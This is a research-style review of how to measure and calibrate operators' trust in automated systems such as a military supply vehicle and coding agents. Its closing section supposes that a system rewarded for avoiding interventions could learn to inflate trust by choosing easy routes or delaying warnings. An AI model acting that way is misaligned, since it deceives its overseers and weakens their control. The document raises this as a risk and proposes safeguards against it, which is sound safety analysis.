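Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular questionnaire in 2000. People rate its 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system". *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found at least 100 reports that had used this scale unaltered.

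Three newer questionnaires measure trust in different ways. In Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (for human-robot interaction), people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, unresponsive and so on. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) covers how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) also covers moral qualities.

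| Scale | Items | Development and testing | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian (2000) | 12 statements, five of them about distrust | Began with ratings of single words; later researchers tested the statements | Answers skew upward; one score mixes trust and distrust |
| Schaefer (2016) | 40, or 14 in the short form, answered as percentages | Intended for use before and after people work with a robot | The paper does not define trust or identify all 14 short-form items |
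| TOAST (2020) | 9 statements | Developers tested its two-part structure and compared it with existing scales | Covers reasons for trust more than trust itself |
| MDMT (2021) | 16 items, any of which people can skip | Developers used statistical analysis to group the items | Moral items may not suit a machine; poor records of how developers chose the items |

To develop the Jian scale, researchers had participants rate how closely various words were related to trust or distrust. Words that scored high on one scored low on the other, so the developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review on a website that grades such questionnaires, notes that the developers did not report how they moved from these words to the scale's statements. It is also unclear whether they tested the statements.

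Other researchers have since tested them in two online studies of 270 people each (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*). Participants read a description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. The descriptions varied either how well the system performed or how much integrity it showed. Average scores were about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better systems, and the scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. This is good evidence that the scale responds to large differences, but participants never used the systems, and people don't always do what they say they will.

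Gutzwiller and colleagues found that the original scale skews answers towards positive ratings. A team that reads an average of 5 out of 7 as healthy trust may therefore be overestimating how much operators trust the system. The bias matters less when a team compares two displays, provided it affects both equally.

Researchers also disagree about whether to combine the answers. Jian's team advised reversing the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and adding up all 12 ratings. An operator who answers 4 to every statement then averages 4, and one who answers 6 to every statement, positive or negative, averages 4.3. The second operator may think the vehicle is competent and still fear that it will hurt someone, but the two operators' combined scores are nearly the same.

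*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) analysed 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people in six US Army experiments. A *factor analysis*, which identifies groups of statements that people tend to answer similarly, produced two related groups, trust and distrust. The twelfth statement, about familiarity with the system, fitted poorly with the rest.

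They then analyzed trust and distrust scores separately, using data from an experiment in which 20 people worked with software that classified passers-by as possible threats. Trust ratings correlated with perceived reliability in all four versions of the software, but distrust ratings clearly did so in only one. This suggests that distrust involves more than doubts about reliability, although an experiment with only 20 people could easily have missed a real link.

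McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups but warn that the wording could have created them. People may answer the negative statements alike just because they are negative. A test team can report trust and distrust separately without settling this question, and can still combine them for comparison with older studies.

Twelve questions are too many to ask every hour, so McGrath and colleagues also tested a three-item version. People rate whether they are confident in the system, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short version performed about as well as the full scale. But all three items are positive, so if Wright and colleagues are right, an operator's growing fear of the vehicle might not show up until the next full questionnaire.

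Trust questions can also change how operators see a system. An operator asked whether a supply vehicle is truthful may start to think of it as something that could lie. Chita-Tegmark et al. (2021) investigated whether trust questions suit robots by letting people mark the ones that did not apply. The MDMT offers a similar option, which is sensible because a question about sincerity has no obvious meaning for a supply vehicle.

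The published development work on these newer scales has gaps. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) rates the original MDMT at 62%, partly because its developers did not explain how they removed items. The database's review of version 2 finds that the developers did not list the final items. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) could identify only 11 of the 14 items in Schaefer's short form. Such omissions make a scale hard for others to check, though they don't make it invalid.

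Researchers most often write their own measure instead of using any of these scales, and it is usually a single question. One question may be enough to track changes within a test, but results are hard to compare across studies that word it differently. Kohn and colleagues recommend taking a short question from an established scale instead. For the supply vehicle, TOAST would be a useful addition to the Jian scale because it scores understanding and performance separately, and low scores on each call for different remedies.

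None of these scales has an agreed score for "enough" trust. Beltrão and colleagues tried to set score ranges for another questionnaire. They surveyed 938 people, who answered the questionnaire and chose one of seven phrases to describe their trust. In the smaller of their two surveys, scores for some neighbouring phrases were too close to tell apart, so the researchers merged the phrases into four. They still advise interpreting the result in context.

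### Behavioural measures

A log can record an operator's decisions all day without interrupting anyone. When a system gives warnings, researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is acting on a warning or recommendation, from *reliance on silence*, which is leaving the system alone when it gives no warning. Many papers simply call the latter *reliance*.

If the supply vehicle gives 40 warnings in a month and the operator acts on 32, compliance is 80%. If it passes 500 junctions without a warning and the operator takes over at 25, reliance on silence is 95%. These rates can change separately because a false warning gives the operator a reason to ignore the next one, while a missed hazard gives the operator a reason to intervene even when the vehicle is silent.

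Agreement rates can overstate compliance because they include cases where the operator had already reached the system's answer. For example, suppose an operator judges 100 video scenes before seeing the vehicle's recommendations, and the two match on 80. If the operator then switches to the vehicle's answer in 5 of the other 20, the final agreement rate is 85%, but the operator followed the vehicle in only 25% of the cases where they initially disagreed.

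Other common measures are the *intervention rate* (how often the operator takes control), *monitoring* (how often they check what the system is doing) and *takeover time* (how long they need to respond when it asks for help). All of them depend on more than trust:

| Measure | Usual interpretation | Effect of workload | Effect of skill | Effect of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with warnings | High compliance means high trust | A busy operator may accept warnings without checking them | An expert can recognise false warnings | A rule may require a response to every warning |
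| Reliance on silence | High reliance means high trust | A busy operator may have no time to step in | A novice may not know when to step in | The operator may not have authority to take over |
| Intervention rate | Many interventions mean low trust | Interventions may fall when the operator is busy | An expert may find manual control easy | The base may require manual control in some places |
| Monitoring | Frequent checks mean low trust | A bored operator may check more often | An expert may need fewer checks | The licence may require constant watching |
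| Takeover time | A slow response means high trust | Other tasks delay the response | Practice shortens it | A compulsory video check lengthens it |

Operators' skill affects their use of automation partly through their self-confidence. Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Two operators might both rate their trust in a vehicle at 6 out of 10. One who rates their confidence in their own remote driving at 4 would let the vehicle drive itself, while one who rates it at 8 would take over. Asking only about trust would not explain this difference.

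Response times are particularly hard to interpret. An operator who quickly accepts a recommendation may trust the system enough not to check it, but one who responds quickly to an emergency may have distrusted the system and been ready for trouble. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence on response times, so a team should not rely on them alone to measure trust.

Researchers can measure trust more clearly by giving people a free choice. In a delegation test, an operator who could do the task decides whether to give it to the machine. In an economic trust game, a participant decides how much money to send to a partner, knowing that the amount may triple. The game is easier to control than real work, but a person's willingness to risk a few dollars on a machine may be a poor predictor of whether they would let it drive near people.

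Averages can also obscure the point at which trust changed. An operator who accepts four recommendations and rejects one has a compliance rate of 80%, whether the rejection came at random or straight after a near miss. The team should record the order of events as well as the overall rate.

### Physiological measures

Gaze is the best-supported physical sign of trust. An operator who often looks at the part of the screen showing what the automation is doing probably trusts it less. Eye trackers can record this many times a second, and modern ones interfere little with the task. But looking is a form of monitoring, so workload and orders affect it too. Timing also matters, since glances at the video feed are more informative when the vehicle is approaching a parked lorry than when it is waiting at the depot.

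Heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) respond to stress and mental effort. In theory, people who trust a machine will be calmer when it is in control. In one driving experiment, researchers used heart rate as part of a combined measure of trust during a simulated crash. Other studies have had mixed results, and attempts to use variation in the time between heartbeats have had little success. Calmness is also not always a sign of trust, because a calm operator may be bored or may not have noticed the danger.

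Brain measurements include electrical signals from the scalp and changes in blood flow. Some of these signals change when a machine makes an unexpected error, so they could reveal what the operator had expected even before the operator decides what to do. However, the equipment requires specialists, and researchers have only begun to connect the signals with trust in machines.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which flew AI agents on the X-62A, also tried to measure pilots' trust. In 2021 the agency described a two-seat L-29 jet trainer with cockpit sensors that recorded a pilot's physiological responses. A safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the AI directed, so the pilot in the back experienced the AI's manoeuvres. This is more realistic than a desktop simulator, but a hard turn strains the body whether an AI or a human directs it. To separate trust from physical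 effort, the researchers would need readings from the same manoeuvres directed by a human pilot.

Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to questionnaires and behavioural measures. They advise against using skin conductance or variation in heartbeat as a main measure, and would mostly reserve brain measurements for research into how trust works. This advice seems right for the supply vehicle. An eye tracker at the operator's desk could show whether the operator looked before sending the vehicle past a lorry, but few test teams could interpret data from a heart monitor.

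### How well the measures agree

People's reported trust and their behavior tend to change in the same direction when a system becomes more or less reliable, but Kohn and colleagues found that the two don't match closely. This is understandable because a questionnaire may measure how trustworthy an operator thinks the system is, while a log records a decision that also depends on risk and workload. Kohn and colleagues recommend using several measures and checking whether they agree, but many studies use only one.

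The 2025 validation of the Jian scale does not solve this problem. McGrath and colleagues measured intentions, and they say the scale still needs testing against actual behaviour.

Another recent approach estimates trust between questionnaires. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) recruited 51 people to supervise simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in an area 50 km square. Participants chose how far apart the robots spread. A tight formation detected survivors better but covered the ground more slowly than a wide one. Participants answered Schaefer's 14-item form before each session.

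The researchers then built a model that calculates a person's next level of trust from their previous level and the system's latest performance. It can weigh good and bad performance differently, so it allows for people who lose trust faster than they gain it. In a much simpler version, each good trip might add 2 points to a 100-point score and each bad trip might remove 8. An operator who starts at 60 would reach 80 after ten good trips, then fall to 64 after two bad ones.

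Williams and colleagues also looked for groups of people whose trust changes in similar ways, so that a system would not need a long history for each new operator. Using such groups could reduce the number of questionnaires, but the model would still only estimate trust. For example, if an operator loses trust because a friend describes a crash at another base, a model that tracks the vehicle's performance would not detect the change.

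### The Army's studies of soldiers

Most of the questionnaire research uses civilians or people with little military experience. The US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023, and an Army laboratory working for it has tried to measure trust among soldiers who might use armed robots. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events involving 114 soldiers:

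| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, with those expected by 2030 and with those expected by 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot | After the simulation |
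| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried new systems with simulated munitions over three weeks; 11 used an armed drone | Before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission planning in platoon exercises | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones and 6 used an armed four-legged robot | Before and after training, then after using the weapon |

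The researchers built the virtual environment from the terrain and scenarios of the table-top exercise, and added mistakes that people and machines had made in earlier events. They also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after the force-on-force exercise. Operators wore body cameras, and both operators and commanders carried audio recorders. These recordings could show why a soldier stopped using a drone, which a score alone could not.

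The live-fire event came closest to testing whether trust depends on performance, because the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones had different levels of success. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its sights and completed a round of practice. These failures are useful evidence about trust, but they make it hard to compare the groups as planned.

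The laboratory wrote its own survey because it considered general questionnaires too remote from combat. West Point, the US military academy, advised on the survey, which included questions on staying hidden, avoiding fire on friendly troops, giving covering fire and carrying out orders to kill. Soldiers compared the machine with a "battle buddy" and could explain their answers.

A factor analysis of the responses from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event sorted the questions into four groups. The first concerned how well the machine followed the mission plan and functioned, the second how negligent or dangerous it seemed, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive questions about trust had negative weights in it. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the survey may not measure trust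 clearly. They suspect that confusing questions, including some that covered two things at once, contributed to the problem.

Their caution is justified because those three events involved only 67 soldiers, who used different machines in different settings, so the groups of questions could partly reflect differences between the events. Even so, the first two groups resemble the trust and distrust that Wright and colleagues found in the Jian scale. A revised survey could keep the combat questions, split those that combine two questions, and have soldiers complete an established scale as well. The laboratory was still analysing its data in 2025 and did not publish trust scores, so the project has so far contributed more to methods than to knowledge of how much soldiers trust armed robots.

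### A measurement plan for the supply vehicle

The supply vehicle's team needs a plan that operators will put up with. Kohn and colleagues cite a study in which repeatedly answering a six-item questionnaire about workload raised people's workload by 18%. Questions should therefore come at natural breaks, and never during a handover:

1. **Before training:** operators rate their general tendency to trust machines and their confidence in driving the vehicle by remote control. A question about trusting other people is a poor substitute, since McGrath and colleagues found that it mostly did not predict trust in AI.
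2. **After training:** they complete the Jian scale, with trust and distrust scored separately, and TOAST. They repeat both every month, and after any serious failure or software update.
3. **At the end of each shift:** they answer the three-item scale, one question about distrust and one about workload.

A survey that uses trust scales also needs a question whose answer the team can compare with the vehicle's record, because a score of 5.5 on the Jian trust scale doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. The team could ask, "Out of 100 trips in these conditions, how many would the vehicle finish safely without your help?" This question measures expected performance, which is only one part of trust, so it doesn't replace the scales.

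The vehicle and the operator's desk should log every warning, request for help and intervention. Each entry should include the time, weather, traffic, software version, what else the operator was doing and which orders applied. After an intervention, the operator can choose a reason from a short list, such as an order, a wish to save time or doubt about the vehicle. Testers can then replay the scene in simulation to estimate whether the vehicle would have handled it alone.

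The team can then pair the answers with performance in the same conditions. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Conditions | Trips the vehicle could finish safely without help | Operators' average estimate | Trips on which operators left it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet route, dry | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Quiet route, rain | 85% | 95% | 94% |
| Barracks road, dry | 96% | 94% | 40% |

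Operators expect too much of the vehicle in rain and rely on it too often. On the barracks road, their expectations are about right, but they keep taking over. The intervention log might show that a sergeant has ordered manual driving whenever troops are on parade, in which case a campaign to raise trust would not reduce the takeovers.

To separate workload from trust, the team can run the same route with light and heavy secondary tasks. If operators intervene half as often under the heavy load but give the same trust ratings, they were probably too busy to step in. These trials should include situations the vehicle handles badly, because an operator who never intervenes will look well calibrated as long as nothing goes wrong.

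Commanders shouldn't see individual answers, because soldiers may otherwise report the trust they think their commander wants. The team should count operators as well as questionnaires, because repeated answers from one operator, like encounters on a single drive, aren't independent.

The team needs to keep each operator's answers together and calculate any later calibration score separately for each operator, because an average can hide individual errors. If half the operators expected the vehicle to finish 70% of its trips in rain and the other half expected 100%, their average would match a true rate of 85% even though every operator was off by 15 percentage points.

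## Keeping operator trust matched to the system's reliability

In the measurement plan's hypothetical results, operators expected the supply vehicle to finish 95% of its trips on the quiet route safely, whether in rain or dry weather. It finished 97% safely in dry weather and 85% in rain. The team now has to measure how much operators overestimate the vehicle's reliability in rain, find out why, and correct the error without making them distrust the vehicle in dry weather.

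### Measuring calibration and resolution

*Calibration* compares average trust with average reliability. The operators' estimates were 2 points too low in dry weather and 10 points too high in rain. If half the trips were wet, the average estimate would be only 4 points too high, which would look harmless.

*Resolution* is how far trust follows changes in reliability. A simple measure of it divides the change in operators' estimates of the vehicle's success rate by the change in the actual rate. Rain lowered the success rate by 12 points, but the operators didn't change their estimates, so their resolution was zero. If they had lowered their estimates by 6 points, it would have been 0.5. A value above 1 would mean they overreacted to the rain.

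The team can make similar calculations from operators' decisions. Suppose the vehicle judges whether the path is clear in 100 scenes and is right in 80 of them. Operator A accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. *Underreliance* is the share of right answers that the operator rejects, here 4 in 80, or 5%. *Overreliance* is the share of wrong answers that the operator accepts, here 14 in 20, or 70%. The table also shows two other operators who see the same scenes.

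| Operator | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overall acceptance | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 14 | 90% | 5% | 70% |
| B | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| C | 76 | 4 | 80% | 5% | 20% |

Operators B and C both accept 80% of the answers, which matches the vehicle's reliability. But B accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, as if choosing at random, while C rejects 16 of the 20 wrong answers.

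With only twenty wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for A's overreliance is wide, from about 46% to 88%. A more reliable vehicle would make even fewer mistakes to count.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that attempts to improve trust should help people recognise when a system is more or less reliable, rather than raise or lower their average trust. Much of the research still relies on a single overall trust rating, which can't show whether people recognise these changes in reliability.

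### How trust changes with experience

Two operators can give the same trust rating today while one is gaining trust and the other is losing it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore calculate trust from the system's record, using two running totals:

trust = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds to *a* and each failure adds to *b*. These totals define a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average. The starting totals and the sizes of the additions vary from person to person. For most people in the study, a failure added more to *b* than a success added to *a*.

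Suppose an operator starts with *a* = *b* = 2, so trust is 0.5. Each successful trip adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*. After eight successes, trust is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. One failure then lowers it to 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, and the vehicle needs 15 more successes to bring it back to 0.83.

If the vehicle's reliability *r* stays constant, trust eventually settles at a level that depends on the additions for success (*s*) and failure (*f*):

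*rs* ÷ (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3, trust settles at 0.75 for a vehicle that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.57 for one that succeeds 80% of the time. The operator would be persistently undertrusting the first vehicle if a rating of 0.75 meant that they expected 75% of trips to succeed, but ratings don't necessarily translate into success rates.

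The model's trust estimate also changes more slowly as trips accumulate. After 100 trips with 90 successes, another failure lowers trust by less than 0.02. If a bad update then cut the vehicle's reliability to 50%, trust would take 60 more trips to fall to 0.5. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume constant reliability. A team using the model should give old trips less weight after an update, as it would with old test results.

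The test of the model used ratings from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones while software that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable warned them of possible threats. For each person, the model used data from the other 38, the person's first ten ratings, and one further rating every ten trials. Its typical error (root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.059 with a rating every two trials and rose to 0.085 with one every 25.

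| Model | How it calculates trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model, Guo and Yang | From running totals of successes and failures | Error of 0.072 |
| Time series, Lee and Moray | From previous trust, recent performance and faults | Error of 0.101 on the same data |
| Bayesian network, Xu and Dudek | As a hidden state that it infers from the machine's performance and the operator's behaviour | Error of 0.139 on the same data |
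| Event-based model, Williams and colleagues | With different rules for better and worse performance than usual | Separate models for groups had a lower worst-case error than one model for everyone |

The comparison favours the beta model because Guo and Yang removed every input except the machine's performance history from the other two models. The Bayesian network normally also uses operators' interventions. The comparison also omits the simplest forecast, that trust has stayed the same since the last rating, so it is hard to tell how much the beta model adds.

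It also fitted some participants badly. Some gave trust ratings that swung up and down, and four almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did.

Williams and colleagues developed their event-based model using a simulated search for survivors. Participants reported when their trust rose or fell, in steps of 5 points, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without a report. They fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second. They found that 59.2% of participants reacted to good and bad performance in roughly similar ways. Another 32.6% were "pessimistic", losing trust faster than they gained it, and 8.2% were "optimistic".

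The optimistic group had only about four people. In the fitted model for the pessimistic group, better performance than usual slightly lowers trust, so some of its numbers may reflect chance. Even so, the models for these two groups had a lower worst-case error than models fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues suggest that the individual models had learned patterns from the first session that did not recur in the second.

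A *decision-process* model also uses its estimate of trust to choose the machine's next action. For example, the supply vehicle might offer a new operator an easy route before a difficult one. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) describes work by Zahedi and colleagues that lets robots manage people's trust in this way. To validate such a model, testers need to check both that its forecasts are accurate and that its chosen actions help the operator and the vehicle work together.

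### The evacuation experiment and training with failures

An obvious remedy for overtrust is to let people see a system fail before they depend on it. Robinette and colleagues expected this to work in an experiment on emergency evacuation. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" controlled by a hidden researcher to a conference room. For some, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before continuing. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

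The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. Robinette said that all the volunteers followed it, no matter how badly it had performed earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

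Following the robot to the back exit was not clearly a mistake, because the smoke was in the hallway leading to the marked doorway. Following it to the blocked room is much harder to justify. Volunteers may also have followed it for reasons other than trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered, including that people knew they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought the experiment required it.

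In an earlier navigation task, Robinette (2015) found that trust fell significantly after a single robot failure. The researchers suggest that time pressure in the evacuation made the robot seem like an authority figure. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and 42 people across several conditions are too few to settle it.

The experiment is hard to repeat with more people because a convincing emergency is difficult to stage. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual version that the researchers were developing for this reason. Other designers have responded to overtrust by giving robots less authority. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites it as one reason for robots to keep out of people's way in an evacuation instead of leading them.

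The experiment suggests that the supply vehicle's operators should practise the decision they will have to make, with the same display and time pressure, and not just watch a video of a failure in a classroom. An exercise could have the vehicle lose track of a pedestrian behind a lorry in heavy rain and then request permission to continue.

Training also has to show operators how often the vehicle fails. If it fails on 10 of 20 practice trips, an operator whose trust follows the beta model above will finish with trust of 0.27, far too low for a vehicle that succeeds on 85% of wet trips. Trainers can use extra failures to teach operators what to look for, but they should explain that they have done so and finish with a realistic mix of trips.

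Ordinary experience can't replace this training when failures are rare. Kalluri cites a finding by Desai and colleagues that operators adjust their trust to the reliability they observe within about 20 interactions. A vehicle that completes 99% of its trips without a failure has an 82% chance of completing 20 in a row. Its operators could learn that it usually works without seeing what a failure looks like.

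### Reliability displays and cues triggered by overtrust

Telling operators that the vehicle is right 80% of the time would improve their calibration but not their resolution, because they still wouldn't know which answers to check. The confidence displays described earlier can help with that. Suppose the vehicle shows high confidence in 60 of the 100 scenes and is right in 57 of them, and shows low confidence in the other 40 and is right in 23. An operator could accept the first 60 answers and check the other 40. If those checks caught every mistake among the 40, only 3 of the 20 total mistakes would get through, and overreliance would fall from A's 70% to 15%.

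Operators may stop noticing a permanent display. An alternative is a cue that appears only when software detects overtrust. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built such a cue into a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. The chatbot calculates separate scores for the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. If the trust score is higher by more than a set amount, the chatbot displays a warning and prompts the language model to respond, for example by explaining or correcting its answer.

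The researchers recorded 144 steps in 15 sessions. Their design called for explanations when users trusted the system too much, but it was corrections that narrowed the gap between the scores in all six observed cases. Six cases without a comparison group are weak evidence. The gap could also narrow because the machine's score rose after a correction, even if the user's trust didn't change.

The experiment is more useful for showing how hard it is to detect overtrust. The machine's score started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. The user's score came mostly from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers. Acceptance measures reliance, which can reflect orders or workload as well as trust.

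Comparing two scores also discards information about the evidence behind them. In this system, the machine gets a score of 0.5 both when there is no evidence and when there is strong evidence on both sides. The two cases call for different warnings, since a user with no evidence should look for some, while one with conflicting evidence should find out which conditions cause the failures. Ding and colleagues conclude that the trigger should use the evidence itself.

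Instead of estimating trust, the supply vehicle's software could display a cue when the operator orders the vehicle past a parked lorry without opening the video feed. This would catch a dangerous action whether it resulted from overtrust, fatigue or haste. The team should then test whether the cue makes operators check the feed before they send the vehicle past, and whether they begin to dismiss the cue after a few weeks.

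### Apologies and trust repair

When operators lose more trust than a failure justifies, a machine can try to restore it with an apology, an explanation, a denial or a promise. Kalluri cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which none of these fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three failures. Esterwood and Robert later found that apologies worked better when people thought the robot could feel emotion, and explanations worked better when people thought it had intentions. Kalluri also cites a study by Tower and Brooks in which admitting a failure before being asked preserved 41% more trust than explaining it afterwards.

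These are second-hand summaries and need checking against the original studies. Kalluri says in one place that a meta-analysis covered 69 studies and in another that it covered 142, so his other figures may also be wrong.

Restoring trust isn't always desirable. If the supply vehicle apologises for missing a pedestrian and nobody has repaired its tracker, operators should continue to expect that failure. The robot in Robinette's virtual evacuation regained people's trust without becoming any better at finding the exit. A better message for the supply vehicle would state what failed, whether engineers have fixed it, and which trips it affects. For example:

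> The vehicle lost track of a person behind a parked lorry. Engineers have not fixed this fault. Check the video before ordering the vehicle past any parked vehicle.

This message should lower trust near parked lorries and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Once engineers have fixed and retested the tracker, a second message can report the results. Operators who still have doubts could watch the new version handle the same scene.

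### How users of software agents change with experience

Software agents provide much more field data than trials of a few vehicles. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* used millions of interactions to study how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands for a user. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

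These users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Interrupting the actions most likely to go wrong would be good resolution, but the interruption rate alone can't show whether they did so. The study, reposted in The Greek Courier as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that the default settings required approval for every action, so part of the change may reflect users setting up the product as they prefer. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, which would leave a more trusting group of experienced users.

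*SWE-chat* (2026) found a somewhat different pattern in another set of real coding sessions. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, and this rate was stable over time, though individual users' rates could still have changed. Users also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, mostly by asking for corrections once the agent had finished. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss most of their supervision.

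Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A 97% approval rate isn't evidence of overtrust by itself, because most commands are probably safe. To find out whether people were checking the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

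Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so repeated approval seems to have made people less careful. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

An independent replication would be useful because Anthropic published these results while promoting that automatic check, and because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose than ordinary users. But it would take a very big change in people's behaviour to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

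People may approve an agent's actions too readily because monitoring it is demanding. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand, though the survey can't establish which caused the other. Asked what would make them give an agent more autonomy, developers mentioned limits on what it could do, ways to see what it was doing, or ways to undo its actions in 59% of responses. With such safeguards, users can delegate more without having to trust the agent's judgement more.

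*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting harmless errors, as Anthropic did, to test whether people actually check what they approve. It also recommends recording how long people take to approve a request and how often they edit or reject one. If people approve everything, the system has more autonomy in practice than its official setting indicates.

The supply vehicle's team could use the same test in simulation or with the vehicle parked. Once a month, the operator might receive a request to proceed, along with a recorded video of a pedestrian standing beside the lorry. The software would record whether the operator gave the order to move, and would block it. The team could then count how often operators miss a mistake, even if the real vehicle almost never makes one. Operators should know that such tests happen but not when, and the tests shouldn't be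 so frequent that operators start to assume every pedestrian is fake.

### Objections to calibration as a goal

Even perfectly calibrated trust isn't enough for an operator to decide when to rely on the system. Suppose the vehicle is right in 80% of scenes and the operator, judging alone from the video, is right in 70%. If the operator can't tell which scenes the vehicle gets wrong, always accepting its answer makes 80% of the final answers right. Accepting it in a random 80% of scenes, to match its reliability, and judging the rest alone makes only 78% right. If the operator were right in 90% of scenes, it would be best to ignore the vehicle.

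How closely an operator should check a system also depends on the harm a mistake could do. An operator may correctly believe that the vehicle is right 99% of the time and still need to spend 20 seconds checking the video, because the remaining 1% could kill someone. A crew operating the Patriot air-defence system may not have 20 seconds. Calibrated trust is one input to the decision to rely on a system, along with the operator's own ability, the time available and the harm each kind of error could do.

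In Kalluri's simulation of human-robot teams, trust was highest, at 73.2, in a scenario with an unreliable robot, where the team succeeded at only 33.4% of its tasks. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust, at 38.2. Because no people took part, these results depend on the rules Kalluri gave the simulated workers. They are a reason not to measure success by the level of trust, but they don't show how often real teams behave this way.

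Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object more generally that calibration requires a known right answer to compare with the system's answer, a stable standard for judging it, and a settled list of goals and options. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is injured. The tool was reliable at finding the shorter path, but the hiker's real problem was deciding whether to take either path, wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

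Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and much of the supply vehicle's work involves such problems. Testers can establish whether a path was clear and how often the vehicle judged it correctly. They can't check an AI planner's advice in the same way when a commander asks whether to send supplies today or keep the vehicle back for a possible evacuation. A useful planner would help the commander compare goals and notice missing options. Measuring how often the commander accepted its first recommendation would reveal little about the quality of the decision.

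Trust calibration can also become manipulation. Williams and colleagues plan to have an autonomous system estimate its supervisor's trust and guide it "towards an appropriate equilibrium". If engineers also reward the system for avoiding interventions, it could learn to raise trust above what its performance justifies, even if nobody designed it to deceive people. The supply vehicle might choose easy routes when a sceptical operator is on duty, or delay a warning because warnings tend to make that operator take over.

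Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting what the system may do with its estimate of trust. It could be allowed to add a warning or ask for confirmation, but not to hide a failure or change its confidence figure. Operators should know that the system is estimating their trust, and testers should be able to see every message it selects and why. The test team should also check that these messages lower trust when the vehicle is unreliable, since messages that only raise trust can't keep it matched to the vehicle's reliability.

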